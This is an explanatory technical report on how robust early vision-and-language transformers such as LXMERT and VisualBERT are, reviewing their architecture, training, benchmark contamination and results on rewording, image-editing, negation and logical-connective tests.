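# Robustness of vision-and-language transformers such as LXMERT and VisualBERT

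## The models, their training and the meanings of robustness

Vision-and-language transformers are neural networks that take an image and a piece of text and return an answer, a label or a score for how well the two match. A transformer is a stack of layers in which every element of the input can draw information from every other element through a mechanism called attention. Researchers first pre-train the model on a large collection of images paired with sentences, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. The most important task in this report is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a written question about an image.

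LXMERT and VisualBERT, both from 2019, belong to the first generation of vision-and-language transformers. Both borrow heavily from BERT, a text-only transformer that Google released in 2018, and both matched or beat the best scores then reported on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly draw their test questions from the same source as their training questions. Researchers who study robustness examine how the scores change when the test questions or images differ from those in training, whether because someone has reworded the question, blurred the picture, changed which answers are common, or deliberately tried to make the model fail.

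### From a picture and a question to an answer

Tan and Bansal (2019) illustrate their model, LXMERT, with questions such as "Is it warm enough for him to be wearing shorts?" Suppose this question comes with a photograph of a man in a park.

The photograph goes first to an object detector, Faster R-CNN, a separate network that other researchers had trained on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and attributes. Kim, Son and Kim (2021), in *ViLT*, describe how such a detector works. A convolutional network turns the pixels into a grid of features. A second component proposes boxes that may contain something, a filtering step thins these out, and a further component computes a vector for each box that remains. Another round of filtering, run separately for every object class, leaves fewer than a hundred. These vectors are the region features. Tan and Bansal keep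 exactly 36 of them per image, each a list of 2,048 numbers. LXMERT projects each region feature f and the coordinates p of its box to the same length, normalises both, and averages them:

v = (f̂ + p̂) / 2

The hats mark the projected and normalised versions. The 36 vectors are unordered, so the coordinates are the only explicit record of where things are.

This front end matters for robustness because Tan and Bansal froze it, so LXMERT's own training doesn't change the detector. If no box covers the man's legs, the later layers receive no features for them. Kim and colleagues say that the detector and its predefined vocabulary (usually 1,600 object classes and 400 attribute classes) set an upper limit on what the whole model can express. They also point out that teams normally compute the region features once and store them, which rules out image augmentation, where training pictures are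 randomly distorted so that a network learns to tolerate distortion.

Meanwhile the question goes through its own preparation. A tokenizer splits it into words and word pieces, and each piece gets a vector for its identity plus a vector for its position in the sentence. Nine language layers then process the words and five object layers process the regions, with no contact between the two. Inside each layer, attention works as follows. Take one element's vector as the query, x, and the vectors it may draw on as the context, y₁, y₂ and so on. The layer computes a matching score aⱼ between x and each yⱼ, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum:

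αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ),  output = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ

In the object layers, this lets the region for "man" take in information from the region for "grass". The five cross-modality layers that follow are the first to combine words and image. In these layers, the word "shorts" serves as a query over the 36 regions, and each region serves as a query over the words. Each layer then applies self-attention again, separately to the words and to the regions. Tan and Bansal count a single-modality layer as half a cross-modality layer, which gives (9 + 5)/2 + 5 = 12, the depth of the standard BERT.

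A special marker precedes the first word of the question, and the marker's vector after the last layer serves as a summary of both inputs. A classifier uses that summary to score every answer on a fixed list. The model outputs the highest-scoring answer, here presumably "yes" or "no".

VisualBERT has a simpler design than LXMERT. Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2019), in *VisualBERT*, keep BERT's 12 layers unchanged and append the image-region features to the sequence of words, so every word can attend to every region from the first layer on. This design is called single-stream, while LXMERT is two-stream because it processes text and image separately before joining them. For question answering, VisualBERT's region vectors don't include box coordinates. Mixing the inputs early seems to help. When Li, Yatskar and colleagues introduced the image only in one extra layer at the end, accuracy on the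 main VQA dataset fell from 70.8% to 68.2%.

The two models are also initialised differently. VisualBERT starts with BERT's weights, while Tan and Bansal chose random initialisation for LXMERT after trying both. Loading BERT's weights before pre-training lowered LXMERT's development-set accuracy from 69.9% to 68.8% on VQA and from 74.9% to 70.1% on NLVR2, a harder task. They tentatively suggest that BERT can already predict missing words well from the surrounding text, so a model that starts with its weights may learn less about how the text relates to the image. The concern that a model can achieve most of its performance from text alone recurs throughout research on these models.

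Three related models often appear in the same studies. ViLBERT (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) is a two-stream model trained on about 3.1 million web images and their descriptions. UNITER (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) is a single-stream model that, unlike VisualBERT, receives the location and size of each image region. ViLT (Kim and colleagues) has no detector. It cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and passes each through one linear projection, and its training starts from the weights of an image transformer instead of BERT's.

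### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Almost every model in this family uses two pre-training tasks. In masked language modelling, the training program hides about 15% of the words in a caption, and the model has to restore them from the remaining words and the image. Tan and Bansal give the example of a caption missing the word "carrot", which the model can identify from the picture but not from the text alone. In image-text matching, the program replaces the caption with a wrong one half of the time, and the model has to decide whether the caption and image match. VisualBERT's version presents two captions, one of them always correct, and the model has to decide whether the other also describes the picture. VisualBERT's general pre-training consists only of these two tasks, run on roughly 100,000 COCO photographs with five human-written captions each. A second round of masked language modelling,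 on the target task's data, comes before fine-tuning.

LXMERT has five pre-training tasks, including the two above. Two more involve reconstructing masked image regions, one by predicting the region's feature vector and the other by predicting the label that the detector gave it, so the detector's mistakes enter the training too. The fifth task is question answering. About a third of the sentences in LXMERT's pre-training data are questions about images, and for the last 10 of 20 passes over the data the model also has to pick the right answer from a table of 9,500. In ablations, removing the two region tasks lowers accuracy on NLVR2 from 74.9% to 50.9%, which is about chance level, and removing the question-answering task lowers it to 72.4%.

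UNITER keeps the masking and matching tasks but masks either words or image regions, never both at once, because if a word and the region it describes were both hidden, the model would have nothing to recover them from. Chen and colleagues also add a task that trains the model to match word vectors closely with region vectors overall.

Fine-tuning turns question answering into classification. VisualBERT and ViLBERT both choose among 3,129 frequent answers and cannot produce any other. For ViLBERT, Lu and colleagues multiply the image summary and the text summary element by element, feed the product to a small network, and train each answer's score towards a graded target that depends on how many people gave that answer. For VisualBERT, Li, Yatskar and colleagues append a mask symbol to the question, classify from the vector at that position, and treat all correct answers as equally likely.

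### The datasets and how they score an answer

VQA v2 has about 1.1 million questions on COCO photographs, an average of 5.4 per image, and ten people answered each question. It was designed to reduce the answer bias of the first version. A program generated GQA's 22 million questions from scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in a photograph with their attributes and relations, so the reasoning each question requires can be controlled. In NLVR2, the model receives a pair of photographs and one sentence and has to decide whether the sentence is true of the pair. The dataset has 86,000 training examples and about 7,000 each for development and testing.

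GQA and NLVR2 use plain accuracy. VQA v2 has ten human answers that often disagree, so it gives partial credit:

accuracy(answer) = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Suppose ten people answer the question "What colour is the bus?" and six write "red", two "orange", one "maroon" and one "dark red". A model that outputs "red" scores min(6/3, 1) = 1. "Orange" scores 2/3 and "maroon" 1/3. "Crimson" scores 0, however sensible it is, because the metric compares strings. The official scoring program applies this formula ten times, leaving out one person each time, and averages the results. For "orange", eight of the ten rounds include both people who said it and two include only one, so the score is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6. Four matching people are therefore enough for full marks. A VQA v2 "accuracy" of 70% is an average of these scores, so it does not necessarily mean that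 70% of the answers were right.

Tan and Bansal report the following test results, together with a question-only baseline, a model that receives the text and no image:

| Dataset | Text only | LXMERT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 44.3% | 72.5% | not reported |
| GQA | 41.1% | 60.3% | 89.3% |
| NLVR2 | 51.1% | 76.2% | 96.3% |

As the text-only column shows, a model that doesn't see the images still scores 44.3% on VQA v2, and 66.8% on its yes/no questions, but does no better than chance on NLVR2. NLVR2 also has a stricter measure than accuracy, the share of sentences for which the model judges every associated pair of photographs correctly. LXMERT's score drops from 76.2% accuracy to 42.1% on this measure, and VisualBERT's from 67.3% to 26.9%, because both often judge a sentence correctly with one pair of photographs and incorrectly with another.

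### What "robust" can mean

That last gap is one kind of fragility. Published work on these models uses "robustness" for at least five properties.

The most intuitive meaning of robustness is stability under harmless changes. If someone rewrites "What colour is the bus?" as "Which colour does the bus have?", or edits an unrelated bicycle out of the photograph, the answer should stay the same. A tester can run the model on both versions and count how often the answer changes, without checking whether either answer is right. Some tests instead use changes that should alter the answer in a known way, such as removing one of three dogs before asking how many there are. Across pairs of original and changed inputs, self-consistency is the share in which the two answers relate as they should, and comprehensive accuracy is the share in which both are correct. Common image corruptions such as blur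 and noise also count as harmless if a person could still answer from the degraded picture.

Robustness can also mean accuracy on out-of-distribution data, where the test set comes from a different source than the training set or has different statistics, though each input may look ordinary. For example, if nearly all bananas in the training questions are yellow, a model can learn to answer "yellow" from the word "banana". This tendency, called a language prior, improves accuracy unless the test set contains many green bananas.

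The banana case raises the question of whether a model uses both the image and the text. Researchers test this by removing one input, or by pairing an image with a foil, which is a caption made false by one small change, and checking whether the model's output reflects the mismatch.

People can also write questions to make a particular model fail, while others check that the questions are fair and answerable. These human-adversarial questions can test for weaknesses that nobody had catalogued in advance. Finally, a program can compute how the model's error responds to each pixel or word vector, then change the input slightly in the direction that increases the error most. The resulting adversarial perturbation may be invisible to a person. Because it is designed as a worst case, a model may withstand a thousand random noise patterns and still fail on it.

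A model can have one of these properties and largely lack another. A model that ignored the images would give the same answers however they were blurred or edited, and would keep its 44.3% accuracy on VQA v2, so anyone who tested only for stability would call it robust.

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020), the most-cited survey of the subject, uses "robustness" more narrowly than its title may suggest, to mean generalisation on a set of deliberately hard VQA benchmarks. Its nine benchmarks fall into four groups: linguistic variation, logical reasoning, manipulation of the visual content, and shifts in the distribution of answers. The survey explicitly leaves out adversarial robustness, on the ground that no adversarial benchmark for these models existed at the time. Readers can easily miss this because the proposed method is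 a form of adversarial training, which adds noise to the word and region vectors during training to raise the model's error. Li, Gan and Liu test the method on changes such as reworded questions and edited pictures, never against an attacker. The logical-reasoning group is also only loosely about robustness, since it includes GQA, which Tan and Bansal had treated as an ordinary benchmark. Part of what the survey counts as robustness is therefore the ability to answer harder questions.

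### Two cautions for reading comparisons

Tan and Bansal pre-trained LXMERT on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs, which include the training and development questions of both VQA v2 and GQA, with their answers. They kept out all test questions and test images, so the official test scores above are sound. But other researchers later built many robustness benchmarks from VQA v2's validation questions, which overlap with LXMERT's pre-training data. For this reason, Li, Gan and Liu drop three of their nine benchmarks when they test LXMERT: two with edited images (IV-VQA and CV-VQA) and one with a shifted answer distribution (VQA-CP v2).

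Li, Gan and Liu do keep VQA-Rephrasings, which rewords VQA questions. LXMERT scores 67.2% on it against 64.6% for the base version of UNITER, although UNITER is slightly ahead on ordinary VQA v2, with 72.7% against 72.3%. They attribute LXMERT's lead on the reworded questions to its exposure to question-answering data in pre-training, and suggest that the same exposure may be why it does poorly on logical combinations of VQA questions. Because the pre-training data also included GQA, fine-tuning LXMERT on VQA v2 and then testing it on GQA does not show how it handles an unfamiliar dataset.

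VisualBERT has a milder form of the problem. Li, Yatskar and colleagues fine-tuned it for VQA on the training and validation questions together, so the same contaminated benchmarks are unsuitable for testing that version. But its general pre-training used only captions, and a tester can repeat the later steps on the training questions alone, usually in less than a day on four graphics cards. Removing LXMERT's exposure requires repeating its ten-day pre-training. UNITER is the least contaminated of the three, because Chen and colleagues pre-trained it on captions only and removed every image that appears in the validation or test sets of the downstream tasks.

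The other caution is that a difference between two models may come from how they were trained rather than from their architecture. Bugliarello and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*, rebuilt ViLBERT, LXMERT, VL-BERT (another single-stream model), VisualBERT and UNITER in one code base. They trained all five on the same 2.77 million captioned web images, with the same three pre-training tasks and the same settings. On VQA v2 the five scored between 67.1% and 68.8%. In the original papers, LXMERT beats VisualBERT on the public NLVR2 test by 74.5% to 67.0%, but under equal conditions VisualBERT came out ahead, 71.3% to 69.1%.

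LXMERT converges more slowly, the common schedule gave it half its original number of passes, and the run behind that 69.1% was the worst of ten, so this result does not show that VisualBERT is the better design. The experiment does show that most of the published gap between models of this kind comes from training data and settings. When Bugliarello and colleagues compared ViLBERT, as the two-stream representative, with the single-stream models across repeated runs, they found a statistically significant difference on only one task, retrieving captions for photographs. Some differences between individual models remained, probably because each model encodes its inputs differently. For example, VisualBERT gets no box coordinates and does markedly worse at finding the object that a phrase refers to.

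Chance affects scores more than one would guess from single published numbers. Bugliarello and colleagues fine-tuned each model ten times on two tasks, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting weights of the classifier. The standard deviation was only about 0.3 points, but the best and worst runs of the same model often differed by a point or more. Changing the pre-training seed had a similar effect on several tasks. A robustness gain of half a point, measured from one run of each model, is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than the other.

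Bugliarello and colleagues also tested the models on a contrast set for NLVR2, which consists of test items that people had altered slightly so that the correct answer changes. LXMERT lost around 15 points, and models that had clearly beaten it on the normal test fell to about its level. The researchers infer that all five models would perform similarly on out-of-distribution data. One contrast set for one task is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it is a good reason not to infer robustness from leaderboard scores.

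### How current models differ

Large vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 have little in common with LXMERT beyond the transformer. In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) describes the common pattern as a visual encoder, a large generative language model, and a connecting mechanism that lets the language model attend to the encoder's output. The encoder usually works on patches, as ViLT did, although Vo notes that some systems still use regions where a task calls for them. The language model writes its answer word by word instead of choosing from a list of 3,129 answers, and many of these models have had further training to follow instructions. Their pre-training data runs to millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web. LXMERT's came from 180,000 distinct images in a handful of documented datasets, so it is possible to tell exactly which benchmarks it had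 already covered, which is far harder for a model trained on web-scale data.

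## Consistency when the question or picture is changed

A simple way to test a model's stability is to change a question or its picture slightly and compare the two answers. In an invariance test, the answer should stay the same, as when "Is the black vehicle a van or a truck?" becomes "Is the black vehicle a truck or a van?" In a directional test, the answer should change in a way known beforehand, as when "Are there any apples in this picture?" becomes "Are there no apples in this picture?"

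*CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) tests models on pairs of items that differ in the question or the picture, and reports three scores. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, self-consistency is the share of pairs whose two answers relate to each other as they should, and comprehensive accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers right.

Self-consistency scores don't depend on whether the answers are correct. They count pairs with identical answers on an invariance test and pairs with different answers on a directional test, so a model that answers "yes" to every question is perfectly self-consistent under rewording.

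Accuracy can also mislead. A model that ignores the word "no" gives both apple questions the same answer. Only one of them should get a "yes", so the model is right exactly once per pair. Its accuracy is 50% however well it recognises apples, while its self-consistency and comprehensive accuracy are both 0%. A model that chose every answer by coin toss would also have 50% accuracy, but its self-consistency would be 50% and its comprehensive accuracy 25%.

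### Six tests built from templates

Jimenez and colleagues generated more than 190,000 pairs from the scene graphs of GQA's validation images. Their program fills roughly 200 templates, such as "Is there a ___ or a ___ in the image?", with objects and attributes from these graphs. For questions whose answer is "no", it picks an object that is plausible in the scene but missing from the graph. It also discards questions whose expected answer might be wrong, such as one about a tyre when the annotators labelled only the car. The design follows CheckList, a set of behavioural tests for text-only models.

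Four of the six tests are invariance tests. The program rewords the question with another template, changes the order of its items, replaces a specific term with a more general one, called a hypernym ("jacket" with "clothes"), or the reverse, or hides the irrelevant part of the picture. The two directional tests replace an attribute with its antonym ("short" with "long") or negate the question.

Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned six models on GQA. The simplest, CNN+LSTM, has no pre-trained parts except its word vectors. BAN, an attention model from 2018, adds region features, and MMBT adds BERT's weights but no pre-training on image-text pairs. The other three are ViLBERT, VisualBERT and LXMERT. Because the published LXMERT's pre-training data included GQA's validation questions, the researchers pre-trained a new copy without them. For a human baseline, five crowd workers answered each question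 in a sample of 100 pairs per question type and test. The researchers used the majority answer and marked a question wrong if it had no majority or if the majority chose "ambiguous".

Each cell below gives accuracy, self-consistency and comprehensive accuracy, in per cent. For hidden backgrounds, Jimenez and colleagues tabulate only self-consistency in this form.

| Change | LXMERT | VisualBERT | People |
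|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 67.8 / 83.8 / 61.9 | 59.8 / 83.6 / 53.9 | 86.2 / 96.6 / 85.3 |
| Order of items | 63.3 / 71.0 / 51.0 | 55.9 / 60.8 / 40.6 | 79.1 / 98.8 / 78.8 |
| General or specific term | 85.7 / 83.5 / 77.4 | 74.8 / 74.1 / 61.9 | 96.0 / 94.0 / 94.0 |
| Background hidden | – / 78.6 / – | – / 83.8 / – | – / 89.0 / – |
| Antonym | 79.5 / 71.1 / 65.0 | 73.8 / 59.8 / 53.7 | 87.5 / 89.0 / 84.0 |
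| Negation | 52.3 / 28.1 / 17.0 | 51.1 / 18.3 / 10.2 | 78.3 / 88.5 / 74.5 |

The order test makes the most trivial change to the question but shows one of the largest gaps between models and people. When the items swap places, LXMERT changes its answer in 29% of pairs, VisualBERT in 39%, and people in about 1%. People's answers are marked wrong on a fifth of these questions, but they almost always give the same answer both times, which suggests ambiguous questions or faulty labels more than carelessness. Self-consistency is therefore a fairer measure than accuracy for comparing models with people here. Much of LXMERT's inconsistency comes from questions that list options. Across the rewording and order tests, its self-consistency is 89.3% on yes/no questions and 69.7% on questions with two or three options, while people's accuracy is about the same on both.

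LXMERT and VisualBERT are less consistent when a "yes" to a specific question implies a "yes" to a general one than when a "no" to the general question implies a "no" to the specific one. If a picture contains a steak, it contains meat, so the questions about steak and meat should both get a "yes". LXMERT's answers agree in 80% of such pairs and VisualBERT's in 68%. When the answer to the general question is "no", and so the answer to the specific one is too, agreement rises to 87% for LXMERT and 80% for VisualBERT.

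Jimenez and colleagues hid the background in five ways: three strengths of blur, a fill of average colour, and a crop around the relevant objects. LXMERT's accuracy falls from 69.6% on the original pictures to between 66% and 67% with blur or fill, and to 61.8% with the crop. VisualBERT's accuracy falls only from 53.8% to 52.5% at worst, and its self-consistency is higher than LXMERT's. But CNN+LSTM, with an accuracy of about 40%, also has higher self-consistency than LXMERT, at 80.0%. A model that gets less information from the picture is less affected by blurring, so VisualBERT's steadiness here is not necessarily a strength. The researchers conclude that the models handle visual changes slightly better than changes of wording. That is true of the average over all tests, which negation lowers, but for LXMERT, hiding the background changes more answers than rewording the question does.

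Both transformers behave almost as if the negation in a question weren't there. Their comprehensive accuracy on negation is below the 25% that random guessing would give. LXMERT gets 76.1% of the plain questions right and 28.6% of the negated ones. If it ignored the negation completely, it would get 100 − 76.1 = 23.9% of the negated ones right. VisualBERT gets 68.7% and 33.5%, and would get 31.3% of the negated ones right if it ignored the negation. CNN+LSTM does best of the six models on negated questions, at 50.8%, because it is close to guessing on the plain ones. People's accuracy also drops, from 82.5% to 74.0%, so some of the negated questions are awkward, but this drop is much too small to explain LXMERT's.

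### Questions reworded by people

Templates give control over what changes, but they produce only a few, stiff rewordings. To build the VQA-Rephrasings dataset, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, had people reword questions instead. They took one question for each of the 40,504 images in VQA v2's validation set and collected three rephrasings of each question. For example, "How many lamps are in this picture?" might become "This picture has how many lamps in it?" Other annotators checked that the rephrasings were grammatical and kept the original intent, and sent 1,320 back to be redone.

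Each group has four versions of a question, and Shah and colleagues measure steadiness across them with a consensus score. For a chosen k, they list all subsets of k questions in the group and calculate the share in which the model answers every question correctly:

CS(k) = subsets of size k with every answer right / all subsets of size k

Suppose a model gets three of the four versions right. Three of the four subsets of size one are then right, so CS(1) = 0.75. Three of the six pairs contain only right answers, so CS(2) = 0.5. Only one of the four triples does, so CS(3) = 0.25, and CS(4) = 0 because the full set includes the wrong answer. The reported score is the average over all groups. The standard for "right" is lenient, since any answer with non-zero credit under the VQA metric counts, and an answer gets credit if it matches just one of the ten human answers.

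A perfectly consistent model would get either all four versions right or none, so its CS(4) would equal its CS(1). The drop from CS(1) to CS(4) measures how much the wording matters. The table shows MUTAN, an older model that Shah and colleagues tested; the base version of UNITER, from Li, Gan and Liu; and two models from *Fine-tuning vs From Scratch* (Jensen and Plank, 2022).

| Model | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
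|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 56.7% | 43.6% | 38.9% | 32.8% |
| BAN | 67.4% | 58.5% | 53.3% | 49.8% |
| UNITER | 71.3% | 64.0% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| LXMERT | 75.1% | 68.2% | 63.9% | 60.7% |

The transformers are more consistent than the older models, but they still lose around 15 points between CS(1) and CS(4). If UNITER's errors fell randomly across the versions of each question, its CS(4) would be 0.713⁴, or about 26%. It is actually 56%, because the errors cluster on certain questions. Many questions are hard in any wording, while for a smaller group, whether UNITER answers correctly depends on the phrasing. Small differences between rows from different studies mean little, partly because Jensen and Plank removed 3,492 questions whose answers were not on the models' answer lists.

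Jensen and Plank suggest that LXMERT's separate language layers may help it recognise a reworded question. They did not test this, and the results of Bugliarello and colleagues under equal training conditions give little reason to credit the architecture. Jolly and Kapoor, in *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?*, come closer to isolating a cause. They trained LXMERT for question answering from three starting points:

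| Starting weights | Original questions | Rephrasings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9% | 54.8% | 9.1 |
| BERT in the language layers, the rest random | 64.9% | 58.2% | 6.7 |
| Full LXMERT pre-training | 73.6% | 66.3% | 7.3 |

With random weights, LXMERT loses about as much accuracy on reworded questions as the older recurrent model that Jolly and Kapoor used for comparison, so the transformer design alone doesn't help. Starting from BERT's weights narrows the gap between scores on original and reworded questions. Full pre-training greatly raises both scores but doesn't narrow the gap further. LXMERT's published weights were pre-trained on VQA v2 validation questions with their answers, which may explain part of the increase.

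At least some of the fragility to rephrasing comes from language encoders trained on too little varied text. The cleanest evidence is an experiment that replaced the language component of BUTD, the recurrent model, and left its visual component unchanged. The replacement was SBERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. Accuracy on rephrasings rose from 54.3% to 57.2%, while accuracy on the original questions fell slightly. The average cosine similarity between a question's vector and those of its rephrasings (1 means that they point the same way) rose from 0.60 to 0.91.

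Before vision-and-language transformers, Shah and colleagues tried to improve consistency by training a model to generate a question from its own answer and the picture, and then to answer that question correctly too. This raised the CS(4) of Pythia, the winner of the 2018 VQA challenge, from 39.5% to 44.3%. UNITER scores 12 points higher than the improved Pythia with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Pictures with an object removed

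In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) created a visual counterpart to rewording by erasing single objects from VQA photographs and filling the holes with a generative network. In IV-VQA ("invariant"), the erased object is irrelevant to the question, so the answer should stay the same. In CV-VQA ("covariant"), the question is about counting and one of the counted objects is erased, so the answer should go down by one. The metric for both is the number of "flips", pairs in which the two answers do not relate as they should, which is the complement of self-consistency.

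Li, Gan and Liu report that UNITER's base version flips on 8.5% of IV-VQA pairs and 40.7% of CV-VQA pairs. The larger version flips slightly less often, on 8.2% and 36.7%. They left out LXMERT because it had been trained on the underlying questions.

On IV-VQA, UNITER goes from a right answer to a wrong one after the edit in 3.9% of all pairs, from wrong to right in 2.6%, and from one wrong answer to another in 2.0%. When erasing an irrelevant object corrects the answer, this suggests that the object had been misleading the model. Agarwal and colleagues infer that models rely on spurious correlations between objects and answers, and find that training on edited pictures reduces flips. Some flips may also be reactions to traces of the painting-over, which the count can't distinguish from other flips.

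The counting result is more serious. In two out of five CV-VQA pairs, UNITER fails to lower its count by one when an object is removed. That is about half the 78.4% flip rate of an older model that Li, Gan and Liu cite. In more than half of its failures, UNITER had counted correctly in the original photograph, so a correct count is often no evidence that the model would still count correctly with one object removed.

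### Right answers without the facts behind them

Consistency can also be tested across different questions about the same picture. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) collected simple perception questions, called sub-questions, to accompany VQA questions that require some reasoning. For "Does this cause cavities?", the sub-questions include "What food is on the plate?" A model that answers the main question correctly but gets the sub-question wrong may have reached its main answer in some other way. The dataset, VQA-Introspect, has 238,000 sub-questions. For 87.8% of the sub-questions in a checked set, at least two of three independent workers agreed that they were perception questions.

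Each pair of main question and sub-question falls into one of four groups. The consistency score is the share of correctly answered main questions whose sub-question the model also gets right:

consistency = both right / (both right + only main right)

Li, Gan and Liu report that UNITER answers both the main question and the sub-question correctly in 56.8% of cases, only the main question in 16.5%, only the sub-question in 16.9%, and neither in 9.7%. Its consistency, the share of correct main answers where the sub-question is also answered correctly, is 56.8 / (56.8 + 16.5) = 77.5%, compared with 71.7% for Pythia. Jensen and Plank find almost the same consistency for LXMERT, 77.9%, although its accuracy is higher. For UNITER and LXMERT, then, roughly one in five correct main answers comes with a wrong answer about the perceptual fact that should support it.

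Jensen and Plank also found that LXMERT was more accurate on the reasoning questions (86.1%) than on the perception questions (75.8%), the reverse of what one would expect if its reasoning relied on perception. Pre-training may contribute to this gap, since it included the main reasoning questions but not the perception sub-questions. It can't fully explain the gap, because BAN had no such pre-training and shows a slightly larger one (81.5% and 68.4%).

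A mismatch on a single pair is limited evidence of inconsistent reasoning, because the model may not need the answer to the sub-question to answer the main question. Selvaraju and colleagues checked whether the sub-questions give enough information to answer the main question, but considered it too hard to check whether each one is necessary. For example, a model could fail to name a dessert and still legitimately recognise that it is covered in sugar.

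### Negation, "and" and "or"

CARETS showed that LXMERT overlooks negation in short template questions. Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) had already found something similar with longer questions in *VQA-LOL*. They started from yes/no questions on which all annotators agreed, which they called "closed" questions, and treated them as propositions. A program uses "Is there beer?" and "Is the man wearing shoes?" to make ten more questions, such as "Is there no beer?" and "Is there beer and is the man not wearing shoes?" The answers to the original two are known, so a truth table gives the answers to the other ten.

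VQA-Compose contains 1.25 million such questions. VQA-Supplement has another 2.55 million, which combine VQA questions with new ones about objects and captions from COCO. Some of these are about an absent object that resembles one in the picture, such as a wine glass when the picture shows only a bottle.

LXMERT, fine-tuned on VQA v2 alone, answered 86.7% of ordinary yes/no questions correctly but only 50.8% of those in Compose and 50.5% of those in Supplement, where guessing gives 50%. Li, Gan and Liu got similar results on the test sets, with 49.3% and 47.3% for LXMERT and 54.5% and 50.0% for UNITER. Accuracy on Compose rose to 86.4% when Gokhale and colleagues gave LXMERT the component questions separately and combined its answers using the correct logical formula. So the failure comes almost entirely from interpreting the composed question rather than from recognising what is in the picture.

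Jensen and Plank broke LXMERT's result down by type of composition. The last column here is the score of a model that always answers "no", calculated from their published answer frequencies.

| Composition | LXMERT | BAN | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.4% | 83.3% | 63.1% |
| not A | 24.2% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| A and B | 81.7% | 78.0% | 84.5% |
| A or B | 36.0% | 51.0% | 41.6% |
| not A or not B | 19.9% | 24.6% | 15.5% |

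LXMERT scores high on "and" questions and low on "or" questions, but a bias towards answering "no" is enough to produce both results without any understanding of either word. Most "and" questions have the answer "no", since both parts must be true for a "yes", and LXMERT's 81.7% is slightly below what always answering "no" would score. Jensen and Plank note that LXMERT answers "no" too often on these questions, more so than BAN, although the training answers were balanced.

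CARETS shows the same contrast with the opposite bias. Its order test swaps the two objects in questions like "Is there a cat or a dog in the image?" LXMERT's comprehensive accuracy is 78% with "and" and 56% with "or", while VisualBERT's is 59% and 57%. VisualBERT answers "yes" to 70% of the "or" questions. LXMERT answers "yes" to 59% of them and gives neither "yes" nor "no" to another 9%, apparently treating these as a choice between the two objects. On "and" questions, LXMERT's answers split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", so a constant answer can't explain its high accuracy there.

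CARETS and VQA-LOL differ in ways that could explain this. CARETS tests models trained on GQA instead of VQA v2. Its questions join two objects, while VQA-LOL joins two questions into one that is twice as long as usual. LXMERT doesn't seem to treat "or" in any fixed way. Its errors follow the answer biases it learned from its training data.

Odd phrasing may explain some of the low scores on these questions, but it can't account for all of them. The VQA-LOL program inserts "not" or "no" at random before a verb, preposition or noun phrase, which produces some ungrammatical questions, such as "Are not trees visible?" Jensen and Plank mention this as a possible cause of the low scores. Everyday answers don't always follow truth tables either. Gokhale and colleagues point out that someone asked "Did you eat the pizza and did you like it?" might answer "Yes, but I did not like it". However, the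 negated questions in CARETS come from templates written for the purpose, and LXMERT got only 28.6% of them right, compared with 74% for crowd workers.

### Did extra training teach negation or the templates?

Jimenez and colleagues then tried to fix these failures with more training data. They generated 95,000 questions from the CARETS templates, using GQA's training images, and retrained LXMERT with these questions making up about a tenth of its training set. Self-consistency on negation rose from 28.1% to 90.5%, and comprehensive accuracy from 17.0% to 83.6%. On the order test, comprehensive accuracy rose from 51.0% to 78.8%. Accuracy on GQA's ordinary validation questions stayed at 70.6%. They conclude that existing models can generally answer the questions, provided that the models generalise appropriately.

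LXMERT's architecture and region features don't prevent it from giving opposite answers to "Are there any apples?" and "Are there no apples?", so in that sense the conclusion is clearly right. But the added questions came from the same templates as the test questions, with new pictures and objects filled in. A model could reach 90.5% by learning which sentence patterns reverse the answer, and still fail on a negation phrased differently. GQA's original training set already contained negated attributes, but training on these had not carried over to the negated questions in CARETS.

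After retraining, LXMERT's comprehensive accuracy on negation is 9 points higher than that of the crowd workers, who had no practice on the templates. This is more likely because the model has learned the conventions of this particular generator, including how it settles awkward cases, than because it understands negation better than the workers do.

VQA-LOL is a better test because Gokhale and colleagues varied what the model was trained on. When they added Compose questions to the training data, LXMERT's accuracy on Compose rose from 50.8% to 85.0%. It also reached 80.9% on Supplement, whose objects and captions were new to it. This is evidence that the model had learned something about "and", "or" and "not" that worked with unfamiliar content, rather than only memorising questions.

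LXMERT was much less accurate on questions with unfamiliar structure. Gokhale and colleagues trained it on questions with at most one connective and then tested it on questions with several. Accuracy was 84.0% with a single connective and 62.0% with more than one, where guessing would score 50%. LXMERT mostly couldn't work out questions like "Is there no beer or is the man not wearing shoes?", which someone who knows what "not" and "or" mean can answer without special practice.

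The same researchers also tried building some logic into the model. They added modules to LXMERT that predict the type of question and its connectives, and a training penalty that ties the answer to a composed question to the answers to its parts. If p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the two component statements, probability theory sets limits on the combinations:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ p(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

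max(p₁, p₂) ≤ p(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂)

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.4, "both" must lie between 0.3 and 0.4 and "at least one" between 0.9 and 1. The penalty pushes the model towards "no" if the midpoint of the range is below 0.5 and towards "yes" if it is above. It improved the extended model's accuracy on Compose only slightly, from 81.1% to 82.4%. In the test with unfamiliar structure, the extended model reached 66.0% on questions with multiple connectives, 4 points more than plain LXMERT.

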